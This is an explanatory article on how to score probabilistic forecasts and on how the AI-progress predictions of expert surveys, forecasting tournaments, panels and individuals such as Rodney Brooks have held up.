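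Suppose someone makes 100 forecasts, half at 90 per cent and half at 10. In the first group 80 per cent of the events happen, and in the second 20 per cent. Reliability is 0.01, resolution is 0.09 and uncertainty is 0.25, which gives a Brier score of 0.17. This forecaster is overconfident but still far more useful than a calibrated one who scores 0.25 by always saying 50 per cent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) makes a similar point, that judging by calibration can penalise useful forecasting. The forecaster could remove the reliability error by saying 80 and 20 per cent instead, which would lower the score to 0.16. Any further improvement would require knowing more about the events.

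Brier scores from different sets of questions can't be compared directly, because the uncertainty term depends on how often the predicted events happen. Where it rains on half of all days, always forecasting the local average scores 0.25. Where it rains on one day in ten, the same rule scores 0.09. A score of 0.10 would be much better than the rule's score in the wetter place, but slightly worse than its score in the drier one. Dividing by the baseline score doesn't fully solve this, because it also rescales the differences due to skill. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores across tournaments whose events happen at different rates.

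### Scoring a date before it arrives

Many forecasts about AI name a year that is still some way off, but a reviewer can score one before then if the forecaster also gave probabilities for earlier dates. Suppose that in 2021 a forecaster gave some milestone a 10 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2023, 25 per cent by the end of 2025 and 50 per cent by the end of 2030. If it had not happened by the end of 2025, a reviewer in 2026 would give the forecast for that date a Brier score of 0.0625 (0.25²) and a logarithmic score of 0.29. The Metaculus forecasters who gave weakly general AI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by late December 2025 received the same scores.

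An optimist who had given the milestone 60 per cent by the end of 2025 would score 0.36, and a sceptic who had given it 2 per cent would score 0.0004. But the sceptic's lead over the first forecaster is weak evidence, because the sceptic considered the milestone's absence only 1.3 times as likely as the first forecaster did (98 per cent against 75). The sceptic may still prove much too pessimistic about 2030.

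If the forecaster had named only a median year of 2030, the reviewer would know only that she saw at most a 50 per cent chance of the event happening by any earlier date. Her probability for 2025 could be 45 per cent or almost zero, and the reviewer can't choose a figure for her. Whoever records a forecast of a year should therefore ask how likely the event is to happen by each planned review date.

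The reviewer can score the whole forecast by adding up the squared gaps for every date, which gives the continuous ranked probability score. For an event that happens at time T, the score is the integral over all t of (G(t) − 1[t ≥ T])², where G(t) is the forecast probability that the event happens by time t, and 1[t ≥ T] is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. This gives partial credit for being close, so if the event happens in 2028, someone who expected 2029 does better than someone equally confident of 2035. The same formula works for a forecast of a quantity, with values in place of dates. All the dates for one event should count as one question in any comparison, however many the reviewer uses.

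### Events that happen early

Scoring a forecast for "by the end of 2030" as soon as the milestone arrives, say in 2026, distorts the record. Suppose a forecaster gives ten unrelated events a 50 per cent chance each of happening by the end of 2030, and two have happened by 2026. The other eight forecasts can't be scored as false until the deadline passes. A list of resolved predictions in 2026 therefore contains only the two that came true, and the forecaster seems to have been far too cautious. If three more events happen by the deadline, making five out of ten, the forecasts will have been perfectly calibrated.

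Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, demonstrated this with 100,000 simulated events and a forecaster who knew every true probability. Whenever Lehmann checked the forecasts before all the deadlines had passed, the forecaster's probabilities seemed too low. He found the same effect in 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions collected in August 2024. Only 35 of them had deadlines after that date, including one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the frequency of events for a given forecast by about 1.5 percentage points.

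The distortion would be larger in a set of AI predictions with mostly distant deadlines. It reverses for predictions that something will not happen. Before 2030, a prediction that something will not happen by then can only resolve as false, so in 2026 a sceptic's resolved predictions may all look false.

The remedy is to select predictions by their deadline, not by whether they have resolved. In 2026 the reviewer would leave out all ten events, including the two that have happened. Lehmann prefers to collect probabilities for each year in advance. If the forecaster had also given each event a 20 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2026, the reviewer could score all ten on that date, and the two that happened would match the number expected.

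The chance of an early result can also affect what people forecast. Hoga and Lehmann illustrate this with a best-of-three match in which Alice has won the first game. If the remaining games are even, she has a 75 per cent chance of winning the match. She could win it in the next game, but her opponent can't win before the third. By their formula, a forecaster who cares 10 per cent more about a score that arrives one game sooner does best by saying 76 per cent. The incentive is small here, but it grows with impatience and the length of the wait.

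They then looked for this pattern in the forecasts of 202 active Metaculus users. When these users gave a 25 per cent chance to events with a fixed date, such as elections, 23 per cent happened. When they gave the same chance to events that could happen early, only 17 per cent did. The difference remained after the researchers compared forecasts made by the same person and adjusted for subject.

People who sincerely overestimate how fast things change would produce the same pattern, so impatience may not be the reason. Hoga and Lehmann reply that forecasts were too low when a question asked whether something would *not* happen, and they think a cognitive bias is unlikely to explain this. But someone who expects too much change would also underestimate the chance that something won't happen. Whatever the cause, a reviewer should expect that forecasts of whether something will happen by a certain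 date will tend to be too high.

Platforms that let people revise their forecasts also need to stop them from inflating their scores by timing the revisions. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the life of a question, weighting each forecast by how long it stood. If the average stopped when the event happened, a forecaster could gain by forecasting nearly 100 per cent at first, because only a "yes" can end the question early, and lowering the figure towards the deadline. Metaculus prevents this by giving a score of zero for each day between the event and the deadline.

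For most purposes, Hoga and Lehmann favour asking whether an event will happen by a fixed date and withholding the reward until then. A panel can easily do the same by waiting until the deadline agreed at the start to score each prediction, even if the event happens early.

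## How panels and surveys have scored on AI

Since 2016, AI researchers, superforecasters and readers of AI newsletters have made forecasts about AI that others have since scored. In language, programming and mathematics, the scores support the common conclusion that experts underestimate AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, describes forecasts of near-term progress as consistently too low. For robots and games, however, researchers expected more than AI had delivered by the time anyone checked, and the results are mixed for AI's effects on the wider world.

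### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it had 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. They made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some for dates only a few years away and others for 2100.

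*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's procedure. Participants first made their forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and participants debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. The organisers rewarded accuracy and written arguments that made other participants more accurate. People typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

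By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The 38 resolved questions probably amount to fewer than 38 independent tests. *The Returns to Science* counts only 59 questions in the whole tournament, which suggests that many of the institute's 172 ask the same thing about several dates.

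Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. But on AI, superforecasters and experts both gave low probabilities to what happened, and the superforecasters' probabilities were much lower.

| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
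|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The ratios between the two columns show that each of these four results favours the experts by between two and four to one. If the questions were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to one. But all four questions depended largely on how fast language models improved, so the results are closer to one surprise than to four.

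By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 320,000 tonnes and the median expert 600,000.

The experts therefore expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better results on AI are only weak evidence that they understood something the superforecasters missed, because people who choose to work on a technology may simply expect more of it. Those higher expectations happened to make forecasts about AI more accurate between 2022 and 2025.

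As in Tetlock's original study, individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules, in this case "no change" and "the trend continues". They did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat "no change", but none that they beat "the trend continues".

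The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple rules succeeded partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. AI benchmarks were neither in those years, so the rules' success does not show that a simple rule would have predicted AI well. A forecast of "no change" would have been badly wrong about every result in the table.

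The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent. The institute will also look again for a link between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, because it found none in the first 38 questions.

Forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks before. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted progress on two difficult benchmarks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that AI improved much faster than they expected on tests such as MATH and MMLU, and that forecasters again predicted too little progress in Steinhardt's follow-up contest for 2023. It adds that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. In the 2022 tournament,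 the superforecasters were further off than the experts, so neither group has been consistently better at predicting benchmark results.

### The researchers' milestones of 2016

A longer test began in May and June 2016, when Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers and received 352 responses. Their questions included 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, each put to a random subset of at least 24 respondents.

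The combined forecasts gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of being reached within ten years, a period that ended in June 2026. Grace and colleagues noted that the outcomes would provide evidence about how reliable the experts were.

Levermore (2023) published an early scoring of the list on the website of AI Impacts, a research group that helped run the survey. He judged that AI had publicly reached 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 15 because many of the verdicts were debatable. The table compares some of his verdicts with the dates by which the researchers had expected an even chance of success.

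| Even chance by | Reached by February 2023 | Not reached by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | Win the World Series of Poker | Beat the best humans at new levels of *Angry Birds* |
| 2022 | Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | Fold laundry as well as a shop assistant; beat the best *StarCraft II* players |
| Late 2023–2024 | Answer simple factual questions; transcribe speech; write simple Python code | Translate as well as an amateur; do telephone banking; assemble any LEGO set |
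| 2025–mid-2026 | Answer open-ended factual questions | Read aloud like a voice actor; write a good high-school essay; beat professional testers at every Atari game |
| After mid-2026 | Show a filmed scene from a new angle; explain its moves in a game | Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition; prove publishable theorems; write a bestseller |

Levermore thought the experts had done fairly well, because they had expected AI to reach about nine milestones by then and it had reached ten. But the totals are close only because milestones that AI reached early made up for ones it missed. AI had reached two of the five milestones in the table that were due by February 2023, and six that were due later. He found that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

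Some games may be missing because laboratories chose not to work on them. The survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it wanted to. Levermore could count only what laboratories had disclosed, so a game that nobody had tried to master was scored as a miss.

The experts' Brier score was 0.21. Levermore calculated that it would have been about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. But answering 31 per cent to every question would also have scored 0.21, although nobody in 2016 could have known to choose that figure. The experts had some idea of the order in which the milestones would come, since the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the milestones. He shuffled them only once, though, and the average over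 all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

All these scores are rough. Levermore rounded most forecasts down to 10, 50 or 90 per cent, so a forecast of 45 per cent counted as 10. Six of the 24 milestones that he treated as 10 per cent chances had come true, which would look like serious underestimation if the experts had actually said 10. Soon after publication he also changed his verdicts on two milestones, which was enough to move the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

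A reviewer also has to choose between two sets of dates. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of being reached, and others for the chance of reaching it within a given number of years. The two questions should produce the same forecast, but the second often produced a later one. For a top-forty song composed by AI, people asked the first question gave a 50 per cent chance within 10 years, while those asked the second gave 27.5 per cent for the same period. Levermore used only answers to the first question, which put AI writing a good high-school essay at mid-2023. Grace and colleagues averaged the answers to both, which moves the date to early 2026.

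Three months after ChatGPT's release, Levermore marked the essay milestone as not reached. OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 later in March 2023. In the LessWrong copy of his post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, he declined to count GPT-4 because that would have gone against his criteria, although its abilities seemed fully developed by February. He added that he would probably update the scores in a year.

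A ten-year review would change several verdicts, and the mathematics forecasts would probably look worst. The researchers' median dates were about 2050 for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition and about 2060 for routinely proving theorems good enough for top journals. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that they had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. A strict judge could still rule that the second milestone has not been met, because it requires the system to work autonomously and to come up with the theorems as well as prove them.

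### Later surveys of researchers

AI Impacts has since repeated the survey three times. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a round that asked 2,778 researchers almost the same questions as in 2016 and 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of that round. It gives several milestones at least an even chance of being reached by 2028, so a reviewer will have to wait to score those forecasts.

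The fourth round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, compares the round's main forecast with the earlier ones. This forecast is the year by which researchers see an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round.

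Nobody can score those dates yet, but the revisions suggest that the groups may not have made full use of the evidence they had. If they had, later groups should have been about as likely to move the date later as earlier, but all three revisions moved it earlier. However, the first revision was only two years, and most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, so the pattern may reflect one large surprise.

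The date also depends heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked a similar-sounding question in the latest round, about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The sample is also a problem. Only 10 per cent of the invitations got a response, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because they now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile its list. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a bias in the other direction, since such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

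In a December 2024 survey, according to Todd, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. That date already looks far too late. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations. Formal validation could take several years, but if the solution holds, AI will have solved the problem less than two years after the survey. However, the median alone does not show how surprised the respondents should be.

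### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Forecasts for the following year have sometimes been much closer. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI, surveyed 421 people on where several measures of AI progress would stand at the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, later analysed the results.

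The respondents came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. They expected much faster progress than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed at about the same time. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

| Question | Level when the survey began | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
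|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
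| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The median forecasts were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The FrontierMath forecast of 40 per cent was nearly exact partly by luck, because it combined two groups who were wrong in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a reported FrontierMath score of about 24 per cent. The previous best was 2 per cent. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30 percentage points too low, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10 points too high.

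The largest miss on a benchmark was on Cybench, and an outdated starting figure may explain some of it. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35 per cent, but a US government institute had already measured 45 per cent for an OpenAI model. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points, to 62 per cent. The same rise from 45 would have given a forecast of 72 per cent and halved the error. Some respondents also thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking.

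Revenue was the most striking underestimate. Its starting figure was also out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the three companies' annualised revenue was around $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue rose to about 4.8 times its starting level. The median forecast for public concern, by contrast, was about three times too high.

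The respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would report higher levels of risk from its own models by the end of 2025. The medians were 60 per cent for cybersecurity and 65 per cent for autonomy, and OpenAI reported both increases within a few months. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the median was 30 per cent. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give much help to people with only basic training. OpenAI then replaced its risk framework in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark the weapons question as ambiguous. Epoch AI nevertheless lists it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the original description. With that verdict, the medians' Brier score on the three questions is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50 per cent each time. Without the weapons question, the score improves to 0.14. A fourth question, about persuasion,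 was voided because OpenAI stopped tracking that risk.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer, and 111 to 149 did so on each question. On average across the five benchmarks, 81 per cent of the ranges contained the result, which is almost perfect calibration. Only 58 per cent of the revenue ranges did. The benchmark figure is less reliable than the number of respondents suggests, because they were all predicting the same five results. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, found that respondents to his own AI forecasting survey were overconfident.

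Epoch AI also compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group forecast the benchmarks slightly more accurately, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.39). The first group tended to forecast higher scores, so faster or slower progress that year might have produced a clearer difference in accuracy.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

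The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) consists of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The institute also reports forecasts from members of the public. Each round of questions is called a wave, and many questions are about the end of 2026, 2030 and 2040.

The fourth wave ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, so the institute knew around the start of 2026 that the answer for that year would be at least 33 per cent.

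However, a reader commented under the post that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. No earlier model had solved more than one, though together they had solved three. Each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points, so the experts' 14 per cent amounted to about two problems. They were still well short, but missing by three problems is less dramatic than a 2030 forecast being reached five years early.

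Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, graded several more of its forecasts in October 2026. He had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. The best score was already 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

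The panel has also forecast METR's time horizon, at 80 per cent success instead of the usual 50. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. METR added a new Anthropic model to its chart on 8 May, before the survey closed. Todd dates the first result of 3 hours to April, which means the record reached the public's year-end forecast eight months early.

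Grading these forecasts before the end of the year makes underestimates easier to find, because a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. For instance, Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion. He says this may prove too optimistic, but nobody can confirm that until January. He is also a member of the panel and chose which questions to discuss, so a complete grading after the deadline would be better evidence.

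That grading should include questions on which the panel's forecasts could turn out either too high or too low. In the fourth wave, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that leading AI companies would be worth $13 million or less per employee in 2026, and a 25 per cent chance that they would be worth $21 million or more. The experts also expected people with up to one year of experience to make up about 7 per cent of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies, roughly the same as in 2025.

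Some of LEAP's other forecasts are easy to misread. One question asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average expert answered 23 per cent. The institute's report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. A reviewer would score the forecast as exactly right if 23 per cent of the panel chose that scenario in 2030, even though most panellists would have said that progress was not rapid.

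A median can also hide wide disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that when the institute asked experts in 2025 whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter of them gave it a chance of at least 81 per cent and another quarter gave it 30 per cent or less. If the Navier–Stokes solution survives checking, a reviewer can say that the first group did much better than the second. The panel's median alone would have shown only that experts as a whole were unsure.

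### Do experts underestimate AI?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks since 2021, but the size of the error has varied a great deal. The AI Digest respondents were within about 13 points on every benchmark except Cybench, while LEAP's experts gave forecasts for programming less than a year later that were far too low. Todd offers one explanation for the underestimates. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable hedge against a slowdown.

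Superforecasters are also no longer consistently more cautious than experts about AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, they gave lower probabilities to rapid progress than the experts did, and they usually did so in LEAP's fourth wave when the two groups disagreed. But by spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert.

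Forecasts of AI's practical effects have no consistent bias. LEAP's panellists mostly expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7 per cent. They also underestimated revenue, as did the AI Digest respondents. But most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd says none has appeared. A forecaster who assumed that faster progress on benchmarks meant faster change everywhere would have got the output and employment questions wrong.

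The surveys also provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests. Most of the underestimates since 2021 concern language models and the systems built on them, so they largely repeat one finding. The main evidence that experts can expect too much of AI comes from the games and robots on the 2016 list, which Levermore checked in early 2023. The AI Digest survey had no question about robots, so it can't show whether researchers still overestimate them.

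Moving every expert forecast earlier is therefore a risky way to correct for the bias. When Levermore shortened all the experts' waiting times for the 2016 milestones by a factor of only 1.2, their Brier score worsened from 0.21 to 0.24, because the forecasts for games and robots were already too early and became even earlier.

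## How named forecasters have scored on AI

Surveys mostly report a group's combined answers, so readers can't follow one person's forecasts from year to year. People who publish predictions under their own names can build a track record, but few go back to check how their predictions turned out.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range and the median answer when a group made the prediction.

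Armstrong and Sotala used the predicted dates to test two popular claims about AI forecasters. The first, the Maes–Garreau law, is that experts expect AI to arrive towards the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which the researchers could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22 per cent) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. They found better support for the second claim, that forecasters always say AI is 15 to 25 years away. A date 16 to 25 years ahead appeared in 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert (34 per cent) and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39 per cent).

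Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates for AI to a spreadsheet mistake, and both researchers agreed with her. They had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. As a result, they counted experts who gave reasons for their dates as non-experts, and non-experts who relied on expert opinion as experts. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, were in both groups.

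Armstrong then compared four groups that AI Impacts had sorted by occupation. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives his results:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

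The groups seem to have expected different things, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The table can't show which group was more accurate, because few of the predictions could be scored. By 2012, 15 of the 95 had failed and none had come true. A prediction that AI will arrive by a certain year fails if that year passes without it, but can succeed only once AI arrives, so every result before then was bound to be a miss.

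Armstrong and Sotala noticed that the failed predictions had put human-level AI about as many years away as the newer ones did, and suspected that the newer ones contained the same errors. The similarity is weak evidence, since "in twenty years" could be wrong in 1960 and right in 2010. Predictions made in 2010 for 16 to 25 years ahead fall due between 2026 and 2035, so reviewers can only now begin to score them. They will first have to agree on what counts as human-level AI.

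Armstrong and Sotala had other reasons to expect poor forecasts. Experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and people who predict human-level AI usually wait decades to find out. The researchers pointed out that forecasters could test themselves sooner by making interim predictions.

### Rodney Brooks's yearly scorecard

Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the robot-vacuum company iRobot, has tested himself in this way since 2018. On 1 January of that year Brooks, in *My Dated Predictions* (2018), published forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human space travel. He thought people tended to underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. He gave each prediction one or more of three labels:

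- "No earlier than" a year means that it will not happen before that year.
- "By" a year means that it will have happened by the end of that year.
- "Not in my lifetime" means that it will not happen before 2050.

Brooks promised to review his list of predictions every 1 January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. In the first review, *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks (2019) marked five predictions correct and none wrong. A strict judge would probably not count one of the five. On 1 January 2018, Brooks predicted that academics would start to grumble about the limits of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) by 2017, a year that was already over. He said at the time that this was already happening.

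By his fifth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) had marked 14 of his predictions correct and one too pessimistic, and had just given his first mark for a prediction that missed its deadline because it was too optimistic. Three years later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions, which many readers had considered very pessimistic in 2018, had held up pretty well but had been "a little too optimistic" overall.

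| Prediction about AI or robots | Label | What Brooks reported by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Correct: large language models, in 2023 |
| The press and researchers mostly stop using the Turing test to measure progress | No earlier than 2022 | Correct |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids obvious repetition | Deployed in 2025 | Too optimistic |
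| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2025 | No demonstration yet |
| A robot that can get around almost any American home, including its steps | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026 | No demonstration yet |

Other judges could disagree with the first verdict. Brooks had predicted something "beyond deep learning", but he explains in the same review that language models use deep neural networks with even more layers. He did correctly predict that the key research would already exist in 2018, since the paper that introduced the design behind these models came out in 2017. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the date.

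He is harsher on the prediction about conversational agents, which he counts as a miss because language models have no memory they can update apart from the text of the current conversation. A more generous judge might have accepted chatbots that save notes between conversations.

The verdict on driverless taxis is the hardest to assess. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the end of 2024, eight years early, Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, had a service in San Francisco that Brooks said looked and felt like one. But Waymo's staff help the cars remotely when they get stuck, so he did not accept that the service was driverless. In his January 2025 review, he introduced a new category for such cases, "hemming and hawing".

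Brooks's objection dates from his first review, in January 2019, when he wrote that "driverless" meant no human driver in the vehicle, "or even operating it remotely". Waymo's remote staff don't steer the cars, but they do give them instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Under Brooks's definition, the cars could count as driverless or not.

### The revision of mid-2026

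Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, settled seven more predictions before their dates:

- Electric cars would reach 30 per cent of American car sales no earlier than 2027.
- A major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area no earlier than 2027.
- Driverless taxis would operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities no earlier than 2028.
- A robot would help elderly people physically with several tasks no earlier than 2028.
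- Robots would deliver packages inside the front door, as a working service, no earlier than 2028.
- Paying customers would regularly fly into orbit no earlier than 2027.
- Tourists would fly to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026.

He counts the first six as correct. He introduces the seventh as correct too, but then concedes that he was too optimistic, because both companies that offered such flights have paused them.

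The electric-car verdict is safe, since electric cars made up less than 8.5 per cent of American sales in 2025. Brooks settled the two robot predictions about 18 months early because he had seen no convincing demonstration of either ability. He will probably be right, but he could have waited until 2028, and a reviewer who closes predictions early is more likely to miss a late surprise.

He also loosened the criterion for the prediction about 50 cities by agreeing to count services with remote help, which made his own prediction easier to prove wrong. He still expected to win, because Waymo served five cities at the end of 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to reach 50.

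However, Brooks's prediction for 2032 would already have failed under the looser criterion. He kept the strict criterion for that prediction, so in effect he relaxed it only where doing so did not change the result. He no longer lists the prediction among the open ones. He writes that he wants to claim accuracy when an event has not happened in the way everyone was promising.

In the same post he dropped the long tables that held every prediction and several years of comments. He will now mention each remaining prediction when its date comes up. This will make his reviews easier to read, but anyone who wants the full record will have to assemble it from the older posts.

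### How much "no earlier than" risks

Nineteen of Brooks's 2018 predictions are still open. He dated seventeen of them "no earlier than" a given year or "not in my lifetime", so he can be wrong about those only if something happens sooner than he expected. In the other two, he predicted a ban on human drivers in part of a major city by 2031 and dexterous robot hands by 2040.

Predicting that an event will take at least ten years is bolder when the event is more likely. If the event has the same chance h of happening each year, the prediction comes true with probability (1 − h)^10, which is 82 per cent when h is 2 per cent, 35 per cent when h is 10 per cent and 3 per cent when h is 30 per cent. Brooks gave no probabilities, so a reviewer has to judge the risk he took in another way.

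Brooks's forecasts can be compared with what other people expected. He keeps a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true. Suppose an executive had given such an event an 80 per cent chance and Brooks had given it 10 per cent. When it failed to happen, the evidence favoured Brooks by 4.5 to one, because he had given that outcome a 90 per cent chance and the executive had given it 20. He would have gained nothing against a cautious engineer who also gave the event 10 per cent. His scorecard is therefore good evidence that he judged self-driving cars better than those executives did, but much weaker evidence that he beat a simple rule such as "nothing much changes".

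Some of his predictions did face a real test. When he reviewed the electric-car forecast in January 2023, electric cars had just reached 6 per cent of American sales after growing by 68 per cent in a year. He calculated that growth of even 50 per cent a year would take them to 30 per cent in 2026, which would have proved him too pessimistic, but growth then slowed sharply.

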